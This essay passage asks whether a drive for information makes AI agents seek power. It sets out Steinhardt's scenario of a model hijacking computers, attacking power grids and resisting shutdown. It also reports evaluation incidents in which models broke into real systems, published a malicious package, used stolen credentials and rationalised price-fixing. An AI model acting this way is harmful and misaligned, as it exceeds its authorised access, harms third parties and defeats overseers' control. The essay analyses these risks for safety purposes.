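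Bostrom describes an extreme case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, then test them repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before. If checking had no downside for the agent and it had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. A small penalty for each check would help in this case, because the benefit of another check eventually falls below any fixed penalty. But for an agent with a lasting drive for information, the penalty has to exceed the satisfaction it gets from each query.

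Another of Bostrom's examples of a final goal, calculating the decimals of pi, is itself a desire for information. An agent with that goal would never run out of digits to calculate, and in many situations it would have reason to take unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Bostrom thinks such an agent would probably be easier to build than a superintelligence with anything like human scientific curiosity.

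### From physics to power grids

In Steinhardt's physics scenario, a model that has gathered facts for weeks seeks more computers so that it can learn faster. It can't easily get into the largest data centres, so it breaks into smaller ones, or into huge numbers of ordinary machines, and runs thousands of copies of itself. It also takes over surveillance cameras and messaging servers to collect more information.

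At some point the model realises that people will discover what it is doing and try to shut it down. To stop them, it attacks power grids, communication networks and defence systems. Steinhardt thinks it could find the necessary security flaws quickly because it has so many copies. In a week, 2,500 copies thinking at human speed would do about 48 years' worth of thinking. The model could also learn people's plans through the cameras and manipulate the public, and if it gained control of drones, it could kill political leaders.

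In this scenario, only the drive to keep learning has to be intrinsic. The model takes computers and resists shutdown as means to that end, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. The drive does have to be broad, because the model also watches surveillance cameras, which would teach it very little physics. A model whose only goal was to complete the user's collection would have no reason to watch them, though it might still seek the computers.

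The hardware is another weak point. Computer engineers told Steinhardt that a large model spread over hijacked home computers would run about 1,000 times less efficiently than on specialised chips, and that smaller data centres were more plausible. He estimates that 30% of the 3,500 chips one cloud company had at the time could have run the thousands of copies he has in mind.

For each of four scenarios, Steinhardt gives a 3% to 20% probability that something like it is possible, given a model with superhuman hacking skills and human-level planning. The probability that it will happen should be lower. In one of the two scenarios he finds more plausible, competing companies build ever more ruthless business systems. In the other, a government's cyberattack gets out of control. The models in those two scenarios acquire drives to earn money or to copy themselves, which suggests that he doesn't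 consider a drive for information especially dangerous. He ranks a terrorist group's engineered virus last.

### Break-ins without a drive

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while looking for information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of its incidents and added a fourth.

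In all four, the model's task was to find a "flag", a piece of secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest in acquiring resources. To upload a malicious package to the public repository most people use to install Python software, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

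This resembles the early steps of Steinhardt's scenario, in which a search for information turns into a search for access and other resources. But Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide what the models had done. It attributed the break-ins to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers edited the record to make the danger to real systems clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

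An agent with an intrinsic drive for information would probably have strayed from the flag to other things it could learn, but these models kept to their exercises and in some cases tried to stop. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, downloaded a company's user data in bulk, which an agent looking for a flag might also do. None of the tests let a model give something up in exchange for useless information, so they can't rule out a weaker drive. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

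The stopping example helps explain how a search for one flag could go so far. Usually, each new query is worth less as an agent learns more. But if only the flag counts, and the agent still believes the flag can be found, another hour of searching may seem as worthwhile as the last. Anthropic has since added a test whose task has no solution within the permitted systems. In replications of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

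Preventing accidental internet access wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

### How much power an agent would seek

A break-in is much less extreme than a struggle with humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often move from one to the other without noticing because they conflate three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals, the second is that many intelligent agents will actually pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his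 goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

A drive for information would support the claim that an agent will pursue computers and access, at least when these help it learn. Whether it would harm people to get them depends on what else it values. Suppose an agent could break into a network where each file is worth a net 0.5 points to it, and its respect for other people's property counts for 200 points against breaking in. It would stay out if the network held 300 files, worth 150 points, but break in if it held 1,000, worth 500.

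Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a stronger version of this, where an agent could achieve enough of some goal to outweigh its objection to disempowering people. A drive that never fades could have this effect, because its total can grow past any fixed objection. The total for the fading drive described above, 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, never exceeds 4 points, so it can't outweigh a larger objection. No drive could outweigh a rule against break-ins that the agent treats as absolute. So whether the drive fades and how strongly the agent holds its other values matter more than whether it has a drive at all.

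Thorstad doubts that training will produce such lopsided values. He accepts that rewards can be wrong and that agents can learn the wrong goals, and he discusses the agent that collected keys it didn't need. But he thinks a model that has learned from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake.

Thorstad also considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent needs information to reach its goal. A superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. It also explained why hoarding keys would be a poor strategy.

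Such answers are weak evidence about what an agent will do. The agents kept querying a broken search tool even though they had correctly judged its results useless. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found excuses for doing it in a business test. Thorstad's broader point is stronger, because neither these cases nor the break-ins come close to an attempt to disempower humanity.

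### What the power-seeking theorems add

Alex Turner and colleagues tried to formalize convergence mathematically in 2021. They proved, roughly, that an action that keeps more options open is best for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as an action that closes them off. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room with two places where it can stay. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and a place in the room has the highest reward in the other four. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

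Thorstad objects that an agent which avoids shutdown need not try to take control of humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem depends too much on how we count options. His example replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. If that would really tempt agents, designers could easily fix the problem by offering them Dreamland. Otherwise, a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, and the number of options was never a good guide to what it would do.

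His most important objection is that we can learn little about which goals training will produce by counting arrangements. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her.

The objection has much less force against an agent with a known drive for information. Such an agent can't learn anything more once it is shut down, so we can predict, without counting any arrangements, that it will have some reason to avoid shutdown. Gallow argues that the case for dangerous power-seeking requires more specific assumptions about what agents want, and an intrinsic drive for information is one. But we would need separate evidence that agents have this drive, because the theorem can't provide it.

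Dreamland might work better on an agent with a drive for information than on most agents. An endless supply of harmless puzzles could keep it occupied, much as random television pictures hold the attention of agents rewarded for prediction error. But the agent might still seek more computers to solve the puzzles faster.

### Curiosity and control in a game

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Empowerment, the ability to choose among many predictable results, is a similar idea that researchers can measure in people and AI agents. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured empowerment in Crafter, a game in which players look for food, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The players had no assigned goal or score. The 26 children, aged 8 to 12, and 24 adults played for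 up to 20 minutes, while the trained agents had a million steps each.

The variety of situations players had visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while their control over the game rose steadily. They reached high levels of control although nobody rewarded them for it. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a desire for variety may guide exploration early on, and that a desire for control may become more useful once most situations are familiar.

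If curiosity does turn into a desire for control, an information drive in AI could be riskier than it sounds. But part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured it. They measured variety by entropy. A player who has visited eight situations equally often scores 3 bits, and needs 16 to score 4 bits. They measured control by adding up the empowerment of every situation the player had tried. If each situation offers four actions with four different results, its empowerment is 2 bits, so going from eight situations to 16 raises the total from 16 bits to 32. Variety would therefore tend to level off while control kept rising, even if the player's motives never changed.

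The study is also correlational. Adults and children who gained more control tended to make more progress in the game, but they may have explored because they wanted control, or gained control as a by-product of exploring. The sample was small, and control in Crafter means being able to make a pickaxe rather than having power over other people.

In a more direct comparison, agents trained with a reward for information gain ended up with more control than the children, but no more than agents trained with a reward for making progress in the game. The researchers didn't train any agents to seek control, because calculating empowerment takes too much computation.

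### Whether a curious AI would keep people around

Some people hope that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he wanted its models to be "maximally curious". He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system, according to Fortune (2023). He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity", according to a later Fortune article (2023).

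Soares replies that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Musk compares humanity with lifeless planets as they are now, but a superintelligence could do other things with the matter and energy that people use. If it could make 100 interesting discoveries a year by watching humanity and 1,000 by using the same resources for its own experiments, and it cared only about discovery, it would choose the experiments.

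An agent that seeks information gain loses interest in whatever it has learned to predict, so it might also lose interest in people once they stopped surprising it. It might learn most of what it wanted to know from a small group of people, or from records and simulations.

Musk's argument has some merit, because people keep inventing things, and an AI that destroyed them could never be sure what it had missed. If the AI had plentiful enough resources, it might give up very little by leaving humanity alone. Gallow's point about having others to interact with also suggests that a curious AI would have some reason to keep people around.

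But an agent can be interested in people without caring about their welfare, as in Byrnes's example of the fire. Similarly, the neuroscientists who studied information-seeking in mice were interested in the animals, but kept them thirsty so that they would work for water.
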